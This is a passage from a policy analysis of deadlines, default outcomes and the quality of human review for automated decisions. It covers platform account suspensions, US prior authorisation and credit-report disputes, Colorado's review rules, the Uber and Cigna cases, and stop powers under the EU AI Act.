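| Date in 2027 | Directive in national law | No national law yet: GDPR | Colorado |
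|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February: account suspended | Written reasons due | No review clock yet | 30 days for the explanation begin |
| 10 February: review requested | Two weeks begin | One month begins | No numbered limit in the act |
| 17 February | Last day to correct a decision that infringed her rights | | |
| 24 February | Reply due | | |
| 5 March | | | Explanation due |
| 10 March | | Reply, or notice of an extension, due | |
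| 10 May | | Reply due after a full extension | |

If she normally works Monday to Friday and earns €80 a day, she will have lost 15 working days and €1,200 by the directive's deadline for a reply. By the GDPR's ordinary deadline, she will have lost 25 days and €2,000. A full extension would raise this to 68 days and €5,440.

Her rights depend on how a human was involved in the decision. Under the directive, a human must take any decision to suspend an account, so the platform broke the law by suspending her automatically on 3 February, even if it answers her promptly. Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers. If a manager had properly considered the evidence before suspending her, the directive's two-week limit would still apply because software supported the decision. But under the GDPR, the decision would no longer be solely automated,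 so she would lose the right to human intervention and its one-month deadline.

In Colorado, the courier's rights depend first on her contract. The act covers work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so if she were self-employed, she would probably get neither the explanation nor the review. If she were an employee, she would qualify unless the company could show that the software was there to prevent fraud, which it could plausibly argue because she is accused of keeping customers' orders. Even if she won that argument, the act's only deadline would be 5 March, for the company to explain the suspension and tell her how to request a review, although she had already requested one.

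## Health insurance and credit reporting deadlines, and what happens when they are missed

Under the Platform Work Directive and the GDPR, the courier's account can stay closed even if the platform never answers her, though she can complain or go to court. US health insurance and credit reporting laws set a default outcome, which is what happens to the decision when a deadline passes. The default goes against the patient in Medicare, where a request is treated as denied if the plan doesn't answer in time, but favors the consumer in credit reporting, where a bureau must delete a disputed record it cannot verify in time.

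### Deadlines for approving treatment

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor sends a request, and the insurer, often using software, checks whether the plan covers the treatment and whether the patient needs it. CMS (2024), the federal agency responsible for Medicare and Medicaid, set new deadlines in rule CMS-0057-F. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private, have had 72 hours to decide urgent requests and seven calendar days for others. The same limits apply to Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, although its private plans switch only when their first contract period of 2026 begins.

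Nights and weekends count toward the deadline. In CMS's example, an insurer that receives an urgent request at 1 a.m. on Sunday must answer by 1 a.m. on Wednesday. An insurer can usually take up to 14 more days if the patient asks, or if it needs more evidence and the delay is in the patient's interest. A non-urgent decision can therefore take 21 days.

Plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace still have 15 days to answer non-urgent requests. CMS and ONC's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act; Interoperability Standards* (2026), a rule proposed in April, would cut the deadline for telling the doctor to seven days starting in October 2027, but the insurer could still take 15 days to tell the patient.

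All these limits apply to the insurer's first decision. Appeals have their own deadlines. If a Medicare Advantage plan does not respond within the seven days, the patient can appeal to the plan, which must give the case to someone who took no part in the first decision. The plan generally has 30 days to decide a non-urgent appeal about future treatment. If it misses that deadline too, the case goes to an independent reviewer under contract to CMS. A patient who appeals on day 7 may wait until day 37 before anyone outside the plan sees the request, even if nobody inside the plan ever opened it. For an urgent request, the two stages can take six days.

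Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires a Medicare drug plan that misses the deadline for an urgent appeal to forward the case to the independent reviewer.

HFMA's *New regulations are projected to bring providers a measure of relief* (2024) reports that the American Medical Group Association, a doctors' group, asked CMS to count a missed deadline as approval and to set limits of 24 and 48 hours. CMS replied that automatic approval was not practical and advised doctors to contact the insurer about late requests. In June 2026, the Federation of American Hospitals was still asking CMS for "meaningful consequences" when plans miss requirements (FAH, 2026).

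Several states also told CMS that they lacked the staff to meet the new limits, and others said that hurried insurers might deny more requests. CMS accepted that insurers might need more staff, at least at first, and offered temporary flexibility to states that asked for it. It did not require anyone to show that they had enough reviewers.

### What the first published figures show

CMS-0057-F also required insurers to publish figures on their decisions, with the first set, covering 2025, due by 31 March 2026. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses the figures from 14 large insurers with about 71 million members.

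| Large insurers, 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of non-urgent requests denied | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Share of appealed non-urgent denials overturned | 67% | 47% | 43% |
| Median response, non-urgent | 1 day | 1 day | 0.9 days |
| Median response, urgent | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 1 day |

In 2025 the law still allowed 14 or 15 days for non-urgent requests, so the figures cannot show whether the seven-day limit works. They show that the typical request was already decided well within seven days. The new limit matters mostly for the slowest requests, but little can be learned about those because insurers are required to publish only the mean and the median.

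Suppose an insurer answers 90 requests in one day each and another ten in 30 days each. Its median response time is one day and its mean is 3.9 days. Both are well under a seven-day limit, although the insurer missed the limit in a tenth of cases. The share of requests answered on time would show this, but publishing it is optional.

Some evidence suggests that the slow cases matter. One health system told CMS that late answers from insurers accounted for 9% of delays in moving patients to follow-up care, or more than 20,500 patient encounters in 2022. Combining all treatments in one figure also hides differences in denial rates. Federal inspectors found that insurers deny some types of care after a hospital stay far more often than care in general, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

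The figures also omit the number of appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest count for Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 changed decisions. About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

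The 80.7% for 2024 and the 67% for 2025 may not show a fall, because they measure different things. The earlier figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and counts partial reversals. The later one covers non-urgent requests at the largest insurers, and KFF weighted it by membership, not by the number of appeals. Neither figure shows how many unchallenged denials were wrong, since people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case. But if only about one denial in nine leads to an appeal, a rule that denies late requests by default and relies on patients to appeal will leave most of those requests denied.

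In July 2026 CMS revised its reporting template and made clear that it expects insurers to include the numbers behind their percentages. The April proposal would require those numbers. Neither change would require insurers to publish how many clinicians they employ to make the decisions.

### Laws that reserve denials to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, reserves final decisions on medical necessity to a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues. This prevents an insurer from meeting a 72-hour limit simply by letting software deny requests. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) adds that the software must base its decisions on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and that state agencies must be able to inspect it.

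*California SB 1120* (2024) gives health plans 72 hours to make urgent decisions, starting when the plan has received the information it reasonably needs and has requested, although a shorter federal limit can apply. This rule lets reviewers work from a complete file, but it also gives a plan that is short of clinicians a reason to request another document to delay the deadline.

Seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). Washington's took effect on 11 June and Iowa's on 1 July, and Alabama's was due to take effect on 1 October. The laws in Colorado, Georgia and Utah take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law on 1 January 2028. Arizona, California, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had acted earlier, making 13 states in total.

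Most of these laws leave insurers free to automate approvals. Georgia's law expressly authorises AI for automating tasks, according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Colorado's House Bill 1139 also allows AI to speed up approvals, but a licensed clinician or similar professional must review and approve any medical-necessity denial based on AI output. This law is separate from Senate Bill 26-189 and fills part of the gap left by that bill's HIPAA exemption. Maryland requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used AI in their adverse decisions, according to the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*.

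State laws like these do not bind Medicare Advantage plans, but a federal rule similarly requires a qualified clinician to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. But if a plan does not respond within seven days, the law treats the request as denied even if no clinician has reviewed it. Human approval can also be nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case in one bulk denial process.

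### Thirty days to verify a credit record

Credit bureaus such as Equifax, Experian and TransUnion collect records of people's debts and payments and sell reports on them to lenders. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute a record for free. The bureau has 30 days from receiving the dispute to carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", or 45 if the person sends more relevant information during that time.

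Within the first five business days, the bureau must pass the dispute to the lender or debt collector that supplied the record. The supplier investigates and reports back. If the record proves wrong or incomplete, or if the bureau cannot verify it, the bureau must correct or delete it. The bureau can restore a deleted record only if the supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate. It must then tell the person within five business days of restoring the record.

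This default puts the burden of proof on the companies. Someone who never had a credit card can't easily prove it, while the bank claiming that she owes $3,000 on one should have her application. But deleting the record doesn't reverse a lender's earlier refusal. The act requires the companies to recheck the data but doesn't require the lender to reconsider its decision, so she has to apply for the loan again.

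A fixed deadline and a large number of disputes encouraged the bureaus to automate. *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012), a report by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes the process. In 2011 the three bureaus received about 8 million contacts from people disputing records. They resolved about 15% of disputed items themselves and sent the rest to the companies that had supplied the data. They did this through a shared electronic system, e-OSCAR, which reduced each dispute to a code or two, sometimes with a short comment. The bureaus generally did not forward the letters and documents people had sent.

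A supplier could then "verify" a record by checking that it matched its own database, which would not reveal a mistake that began there. The bureaus have since added a way to forward documents, and these figures are too old to show how much of the process software handles today. But in January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million over failings that included ignoring people's evidence, and sued Experian, alleging that it conducted sham investigations.

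The rule also invites abuse from the other side. Some credit repair companies dispute accurate debts in bulk, hoping that a supplier will fail to answer within 30 days. If a supplier misses 2% of disputes in each round, and each round is independent, a company that disputes the same debt ten times has an 18% chance of getting it deleted at least once:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The act limits this by letting a bureau reject a dispute as frivolous, for example if it contains too little information to investigate. The bureau must send its reasons within five business days. In *Warner v. Experian* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a credit repair company's letter did not trigger the bureau's duties because the customer had played no part in preparing it.

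These defences can also shut out honest people. The CFPB reported in January 2022 that the three bureaus had granted relief in under 2% of the complaints it examined from 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The bureaus often withheld a full response because they suspected a third party had sent the complaint. A template letter or a helper's address is weak evidence of abuse, because people who struggle with paperwork are the most likely to use them.

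### Who pays for a missed deadline

Michigan's 2022 law on prior authorisation treats a request as granted if the insurer does not act on it in time. In the Netherlands, a public authority that is late with a decision owes the applicant a daily payment, starting two weeks after the applicant sends a formal reminder. Under rates set in 2019, the total can reach €1,442.

| Default outcome | Example | Who bears the cost of delay | How someone could abuse it |
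|---|---|---|---|
| The decision stands | GDPR human intervention | The affected person | The organisation ignores requests |
| Silence counts as a denial that the person can appeal | Medicare Advantage, first decision | The patient | The plan lets expensive requests lapse |
| The request succeeds | Michigan prior authorisation | The insurer, and its members through their premiums | Doctors send weak requests in bulk, or the insurer denies requests just before the deadline |
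| The organisation deletes the data | US credit reports | The bureau, and lenders who lose accurate records | Companies file mass disputes |
| The case moves to an outside reviewer | Medicare Advantage appeals | The patient, who waits again, and whoever pays the reviewer | The plan passes on work it should have done |
| The organisation owes compensation | Dutch public authorities | The organisation or taxpayers | People file requests to collect the payment |

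Automatic approval gives an organisation the strongest reason to answer requests, but it doesn't ensure that the organisation reviews them properly. An insurer with 500 unread requests on day 7 can avoid approving them by denying them all. Automatic approval therefore needs to be paired with something like a law requiring a clinician to decide denials, so that denying a request takes more work than clicking a button. CMS's objection is weaker for treatments that a doctor has already ordered, where the main cost of a mistaken approval is usually money, than for treatments that might be unsafe.

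Sending late cases to an outside reviewer means that neither side wins just because a deadline passed, and it may improve the organisation's own work. Medicare Advantage plans must send a case to the independent reviewer whenever they uphold a denial. The federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to examine appeals more closely, which could partly explain why they overturn more denials than Medicaid and marketplace plans do. The drawback is that people must wait a second time for a decision. Since CMS contracts with the reviewer, a plan that misses its deadline also creates work at the agency's expense, unless the agency charges the plan for it.

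Compensation leaves the decision in place, so it suits cases where an automatic reversal would be dangerous or would hurt someone else. It works only if the payment exceeds what the organisation saves by not doing the review. The payment can also attract claims. In the Netherlands, some people filed freedom of information requests mainly to collect it, and in 2016 the country removed the automatic payment for such requests.

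### Defaults for benefits, hiring and suspended accounts

For public benefits, the best default depends on whether the person is already receiving money. If software stops an existing payment and the agency misses its review deadline, the payment should resume until a human decides. The person may need the money for rent, and the agency can still stop the payment later. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare payments.

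Automatic approval is riskier for new claims, because a fraud ring could file thousands of false unemployment claims and wait for an overloaded agency to miss the deadline. The risk would be greatest when the agency was busiest. It would be safer for the agency to make a limited provisional payment to people whose identity it has confirmed, and for an outside reviewer to decide the full claim. Medicaid has a similar arrangement for medicines. It must decide on requests for most outpatient drugs within 24 hours, and in an emergency the patient must receive at least a 72-hour supply.

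Automatic approval works badly for hiring. An employer with one vacancy cannot hire every applicant whose review is late, and it may already have filled the job by the deadline. While the vacancy is open, the default could be that the applicant moves on to the next stage, such as an interview, as if she had passed the software's test. Once the job is filled, the only remedy left is compensation. If a proper review takes 15 minutes of a recruiter's time at $40 an hour, it costs the employer $10, so even a $50 payment for a late review would make it cheaper to do the review on time. To discourage people from applying just for the money, the law could limit payments to applicants who met the job's stated minimum requirements.

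If a platform misses the deadline for reviewing a suspended account, the natural default is to reopen the account, since the platform can close it again after a proper review. Deleting the disputed record, as a credit bureau would, is less suitable because the platform may need the record for that review. Preventing the software from suspending the account again on the same evidence would be enough.

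If the platform gives a specific reason to think reopening the account would endanger someone, the case should go to an outside reviewer at the platform's expense. The account would stay closed during the review, so a courier who is later cleared should receive her lost earnings from the day the platform missed its deadline. At €80 a working day, a four-week review would cost the platform €1,600 plus the reviewer's fee, which gives it a reason not to claim danger in every case.

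## What counts as a real human review

An organisation can meet a review deadline by having someone click "confirm", so a deadline helps people only if the law also specifies what a reviewer must do before answering.

In an example from the August draft of Colorado's rules (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, 2026), a property company's software predicts that a low-income tenant is unlikely to pay her rent, and the company refuses to renew her lease. The software counted several violations of her rental agreement but had no record that an investigation had cleared her of some of them. She sends the company proof and asks for a human review.

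The reviewer could fail her in several ways. If he has no authority to change the result, his agreement doesn't help her. If he sees only the software's prediction, he never reads her proof. If he doesn't know that the software ignores how investigations ended, he may assume it has already taken her defence into account. If his own manager refused the renewal, he may be afraid to reverse it. And if he has 90 seconds for the case, he can't make much use of his authority or training.

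Two regulators have published guidance on what reviewers need. *Human review* is part of the audit guidance of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for the EU's own institutions. The table compares both with Colorado's texts and California's test of human involvement.

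| What the reviewer needs | Colorado's act | Colorado's August draft | California | ICO | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The underlying evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | In part |
| Training or knowledge of the system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independence | No | Yes, where feasible | No | Yes | In part |
| Enough time for each case | No | No, but requires timestamps | No | Yes | Yes |

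Only the non-binding guidance covers the reviewer's time. Time is also the most expensive item in the table, because a company can grant authority in a job description and train a reviewer in a few days, but it has to pay for the reviewer's time on every case.

### Colorado's definition

The Colorado General Assembly defines "meaningful human review" as review by a person the deployer designates who can "approve, modify, or override" the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". They must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

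The word "available" could weaken the evidence requirement. A company that kept only the score might argue that it had no primary evidence to consider. The August draft partly addresses this by requiring deployers to let people submit evidence with their request, so the tenant's proof would be available even if the company had kept no evidence itself.

The ban on defaulting is harder to interpret. A weak reading is that the reviewer must check something before accepting the software's output. A stronger one is that the reviewer must reach a conclusion from the evidence, without presuming the output is right. Under either reading, the reviewer can still agree with the software, because it may be right.

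The two readings give different results in close cases. Suppose the tenant's proof clears her of two of five violations. On the weak reading, the reviewer can read the proof, find that it doesn't clearly refute the prediction, and let the refusal stand. On the stronger reading, he has to decide for himself whether a tenant with three violations and her payment history is likely to pay. The stronger reading fits the word "default" better, since a default applies when nobody has made a choice.

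A regulator can't observe whether a reviewer defaulted to the system's decision, so it can only look for indirect evidence, such as which documents the reviewer opened, how long they spent and whether their reasons mention anything specific to the tenant.

### The August draft on independence and method

The act doesn't mention reviewer independence. The August draft requires that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. It also bars upper management from steering the reviewer and requires the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation.

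In *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the attorney general, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to remove these conditions. He argued that they go beyond the act and would be difficult for small businesses and for specialised fields with few qualified reviewers. The difficulty is real for a landlord with two employees, but the words "whenever feasible" already allow for it. The protection from retaliation has no such exception and shouldn't need one, because a reviewer who expects to lose his job for reversing a decision has no real authority to reverse it.

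The draft also requires the reviewer to choose a type of review that could change the result. Running the software again would not help the tenant, because it would still lack the results of the investigation, so the reviewer would have to read her proof. If instead her file was correct, showed no violations and recorded every payment on time, the fault would probably be in the software, and the reviewer would have to examine the software.

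Another example in the draft is less convincing. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off, and confirms the refusal. The draft does not require him to review the underlying evidence. His check may be enough if the customer only hoped for an exception to the cut-off. But the act requires every reviewer to consider available, relevant primary evidence, with no exemption for software that works as designed. If the customer had sent proof that the score was based on someone else's debt, checking the software would not address the complaint.

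The draft bans automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. Crenshaw objected that this would make reviews slow and costly for companies with thousands of refusals, particularly in insurance and finance. But the act excludes databases and tools that only organise information, so a reviewer could still search the tenant's file electronically, though not use a second program to predict whether she would pay. The draft is not entirely consistent, since it also allows a review to consist of correcting the original software and rerunning the decision.

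Crenshaw made a stronger point about a sentence under which a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". He asked for the rules to add that agreeing with the software doesn't show that a review wasn't meaningful. Without that addition, a company could make its reviews look better by reversing a few decisions at random.

### Timing and records in the draft

The August draft would set a deadline for human review, which the act lacks. The deployer would have to confirm receipt within ten days, then complete the review and answer the person within 45 days of the request. This limit is separate from the 45-day limit for requests about personal data. Crenshaw pointed out that the draft allows no extension for complex cases, such as those that require an audit of the software.

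The deployer must also suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". Crenshaw warned that this could force a lender to suspend a credit refusal or a landlord to delay ending a lease. Suspending the refusal of a new loan has little effect unless the bank lends the money, but a tenant can stay in her flat for another 45 days and keep paying rent.

For each review, the deployer would have to keep a record of:

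- the reviewer's identity, authority and training;
- timestamps;
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the person sent;
- the reviewer's access to information about the software's purpose, limitations, inputs and main factors;
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output;
- a written justification.

The person would also receive reasons, which must relate to the evidence in the case. A general description of how the software works would not be enough.

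Crenshaw argued that such detailed records would expose companies to litigation, and asked that they include only what is necessary to show compliance. But it's hard to see which item a company could leave out and still show that a trained person with authority had considered the evidence. The records would also protect a careful company, which would otherwise have only its word to show that it had reviewed a decision properly.

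If anything, the list requires too little. It covers the evidence *available* to the reviewer, so a company could comply by logging that the tenant's proof was in the folder, even if nobody opened it. In a comment on the October draft, Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill asked for records made at the time of the decision that show what the human decision-maker considered. Logging which documents the reviewer opened would be an easy first step, though it wouldn't show whether the reviewer read them.

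### From the October draft to the adopted rules

The attorney general issued an interim draft on 6 October, which moved the section on human review from Rule 7.7 to Rule 8.7. At the hearing on 26 October, groups from technology, banking and other industries complained that the draft rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, wanted stronger rules. Its counsel, Kara Williams, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The store card example gives that criticism some support, because a company could answer many complaints by confirming that its software ran normally.

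The Chamber and EPIC were partly arguing about different risks. The Chamber mainly feared that a company could review a case properly and still break the rules, for example because its only expert reported to the wrong person. EPIC worried that a company could satisfy the rules and leave the affected person no better off. Better records would help with both problems, since they would let a regulator judge what happened in the review and rely less on the organisation chart.

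The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), published in a recruitment newsletter. The department revised the rules after August, so deployers should check the adopted text for their exact duties.

One adopted provision covers human approval in hiring. If software ranks, scores or recommends an applicant and the employer looks at the output before or while deciding, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. According to Staney, an employer can rebut this presumption with evidence of what else the decision-maker examined, how much time they had, and whether they had authority to disagree.

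Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, described two possible standards in the August proposal. Under one, the software had to have more than a trifling effect on the decision, and under the other it had to be a substantial factor. The October draft adopted the second, which the Chamber preferred. Crenshaw still objected that the draft's presumption applied whenever the decision matched the output, and so "penalizes accuracy". He is right that a match doesn't prove influence, but the presumption only makes the act apply to a decision, and the employer holds the evidence that could rebut it.

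In Colorado, the presumption makes the time a decision-maker spent relevant evidence, though it sets no minimum. It doesn't determine whether a later review is adequate, but the attorney general could reasonably ask how much time the reviewer spent.

### Uber's two reviewers

An Amsterdam district court had already examined similar evidence in 2021. Uber's software had flagged several drivers for suspected fraud, and Uber had closed their accounts. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions. Uber replied that specialists in its risk team had investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The court accepted Uber's explanation.

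In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement in Uber's decisions about drivers was not much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees involved had, and there was no sign that they had spoken to the drivers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated under the GDPR.

The court put the burden on Uber to show what its staff had done, which is sensible because a driver can't know what happened inside the risk team. It also wasn't satisfied by the number of reviewers. EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, which can catch careless mistakes. But if both reviewers see only the software's fraud flag, the second will probably agree with the first for the same reason.

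The court did not say how long Uber's staff should have spent on a review. An investigator could have spent an hour on a driver's trip data and still missed an innocent explanation that the driver would have given in a short phone call.

### British and European guidance on workload

ICO expects organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their work. Reviewers should be independent and able to influence senior decisions, and their job descriptions should reflect those reporting lines. Organisations should log overrides and the reasons for them, and record what reviewers considered. ICO suggests "mystery shopping" as an option, in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to test whether reviewers are checking.

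Neither "manageable" nor "appropriate" has a numerical threshold. A company that gives each reviewer 200 cases a day could call that manageable, and an auditor could not dispute it without knowing how long the cases take to review.

EDPS is more specific. Its checklist includes:

- realistic time frames for oversight tasks;
- a maximum workload for each shift;
- no other tasks while a person is overseeing the system;
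- compulsory "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

The EDPS checklist also covers the authority to stop a system. EDPS lets each institution choose its own workload limit and states that the checklist is not a formal test of compliance. An institution could therefore check off the workload item with a limit of 500 cases per shift.

A workload limit depends on the item on other tasks. Suppose a reviewer may handle no more than 24 cases in a six-hour shift, an average of 15 minutes each. If her manager also expects her to answer phones for four of those hours, the average falls to five minutes, even though she is still within the limit. Keeping the six hours free for review also removes much of the manager's reason to hurry her, because he can't give her more cases or other work if she finishes early.

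### Cigna's bulk denials

Reviews at Cigna, a US health insurer, averaged 1.2 seconds, which shows how short they can become without a required minimum. The company's software checked whether a test or treatment was one that Cigna considered acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the denial. According to ProPublica's March 2023 report, doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months of 2022. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening patients' files.

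At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At one minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 16 doctors over the two months. Even a minute is short for reading a medical file, so not reading the files saved a large amount of doctors' time.

Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, describing the process as a simple way to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and procedures. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received care. Reviewing claims after care lowers the medical risk, but a denial can still leave the patient with the bill.

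Patients filed a proposed class action, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in a federal court in California in July 2023. They argue that their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and that signing in bulk does not count as making that decision. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and allowed others to continue. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

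Laws that only require a clinician to issue denials would not have stopped this process, but Colorado's definition would be harder to satisfy. Nobody can consider the primary evidence in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low is strong evidence that reviewers are defaulting to the system's output, even where the law sets no minimum review time.

### Would a minimum review time work?

A minimum review time would make bulk approval illegal without requiring a regulator to prove what a reviewer was thinking. It would also remove most of the financial reason for bulk approval, because a company that must pay for ten minutes of a reviewer's time either way saves nothing by discouraging him from reading the file.

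The simplest way to cheat would be to open many files at once. A reviewer who opens ten files, waits ten minutes and closes them all has ten records of a ten-minute review. A regulator can catch this by adding up the times. If someone logs 60 ten-minute reviews in a six-hour shift, the recorded times add up to ten hours. The rule therefore has to count each minute towards one case only.

Idling is harder to catch. A reviewer can open the tenant's file, decide in five seconds to confirm the refusal, and look at his phone until the button becomes active. His total hours would look normal. Software that tracks scrolling and mouse movements might expose some of this, but reviewers would learn to scroll, and the monitoring would be intrusive. Specific written reasons are a better check, although reviewers can paste them or have a chatbot write them.

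A minimum also wastes time on easy cases. If half of the reviewer's 24 cases are obvious mistakes that she can correct in two minutes each, she has 28 minutes of her six hours for each of the other 12. With a 15-minute minimum for every case, she would waste 156 minutes waiting on the obvious mistakes and have only 15 minutes for each difficult case. A workload limit gives her the same average time per case and lets her spend more of it on the difficult ones.

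Much of this waste disappears if the minimum applies only when the reviewer upholds a decision against someone. She could then reverse an obvious mistake at once. But a reviewer with a long queue could also save time by reversing doubtful decisions. That may be tolerable for a cheap medical test, but not for a large loan or a claim that may be fraudulent.

The right minimum review time also depends on the type of case. A minimum could work for denials of a particular treatment, where the files and questions may be similar. It makes little sense for a store card with a fixed credit score cut-off, where confirming that a score of 580 is below 620 takes seconds and the real dispute is whether 580 is correct. In a decision to close a courier's account, the evidence could be one photograph or six months of location data. A minimum short enough for the photograph would do almost nothing to ensure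 a proper review of the location data, and reviewers might come to treat it as the normal time for both.

A regulator could set a minimum review time by timing experienced reviewers as they decide a sample of files without seeing the software's output. The EDPS already recommends periodically testing staff without the software's support, and an institution could time those tests. If nine out of ten careful reviews took at least six minutes, the law could presume that a shorter review upholding a refusal was inadequate, unless the organisation showed why that case was simple. An insurer could easily show this for a duplicate claim but would struggle to show it for 300,000 denials.

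## Powers to override a decision or stop a system, and the records they leave

A careful review can correct one decision, but the same fault may affect many others.

Suppose a European city starts using AI software in January 2028 that suspends housing benefit when it detects undeclared income. After an update on Monday 7 February, the software counts the same wage twice whenever an employer changes its name. A reviewer can override the suspension for one claimant. To protect the others, the city can pause a class of decisions, in this case every automatic suspension where the employer's name has changed, or it can shut the whole system down. No law settles all the details, but the city could reasonably divide the powers like this:

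| | Override one result | Pause a class of decisions | Shut the system down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Every reviewer | A duty manager, and a risk officer who doesn't report to that manager | The head of the benefits office, and the risk officer |
| What triggers it | Evidence in the file | Repeated overrides for the same reason, or a preset limit | A fault whose extent nobody knows, or a ruling that the method is unlawful |
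| What happens instead | The reviewer's decision applies | Staff decide those cases, and payments continue meanwhile | Staff decide everything, urgent cases first, and existing payments continue |
| Who may restart it | No restart, and the software must not reimpose its result | A named official, after testing the repair | The head of the office, after an independent check |

Individual reviewers may not notice that a pause is needed. Suppose the city has ten reviewers who each handle 12 contested suspensions a day, and 5% of these involve a double-counted wage. There are then 30 such cases a week, but the average reviewer sees only three among 60 files. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study many results over days or weeks and change the system. If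 the reviewers record why they override each suspension, the risk officer can find all 30 by searching the records for double-counted wages.

Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognize when to act and enough control to do so. Someone with responsibility but no control cannot prevent harm, though their presence may reassure others.

Stopping software can do harm too. If the city's program also approves new claims, shutting it down leaves new claimants without money until staff work through the claims. Pausing only the suspensions avoids this. The ICO suggests that organisations consider arranging a fallback in advance, such as manual decisions, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the fault.

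### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Those people must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The act doesn't define a safe state. An industrial robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but halting a benefits system could leave people unable to pay their rent.

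The provider has to supply these controls only "as appropriate and proportionate". If its software only recommended decisions, it might argue that no stop button is needed because staff can ignore the recommendations. The city's software suspends payments by itself, so that argument wouldn't apply.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That authority should include stopping the system, since Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt it. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so the city could let all ten reviewers override decisions but authorise only one manager to stop the system. If that manager were away when the update went wrong, nobody present would be authorised to stop it.

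Article 26 also obliges the deployer itself to suspend use of the system if it has reason to consider that using it according to the instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The threshold is fairly low, because the deployer needn't be certain that the system is faulty. The city might still claim that double-counting wages is an accounting error that doesn't threaten anyone's rights, but this would be hard to defend once families had lost their rent money.

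The article doesn't specify when a deployer may resume using the system or who decides. The city could therefore suspend the software and restart it the next day without repairing anything, although the duty to suspend it would immediately apply again.

Banks and other regulated financial firms can meet Article 26's monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so a bank that discovers a serious fault in its credit-scoring software should still have to suspend it.

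The AI Act is strictest about facial recognition and similar technology. Police who use it on recordings to search for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop that use immediately and delete the personal data linked to it. Because someone outside the police has the power to stop the search, it can end without the police admitting a mistake. For live or recorded remote identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

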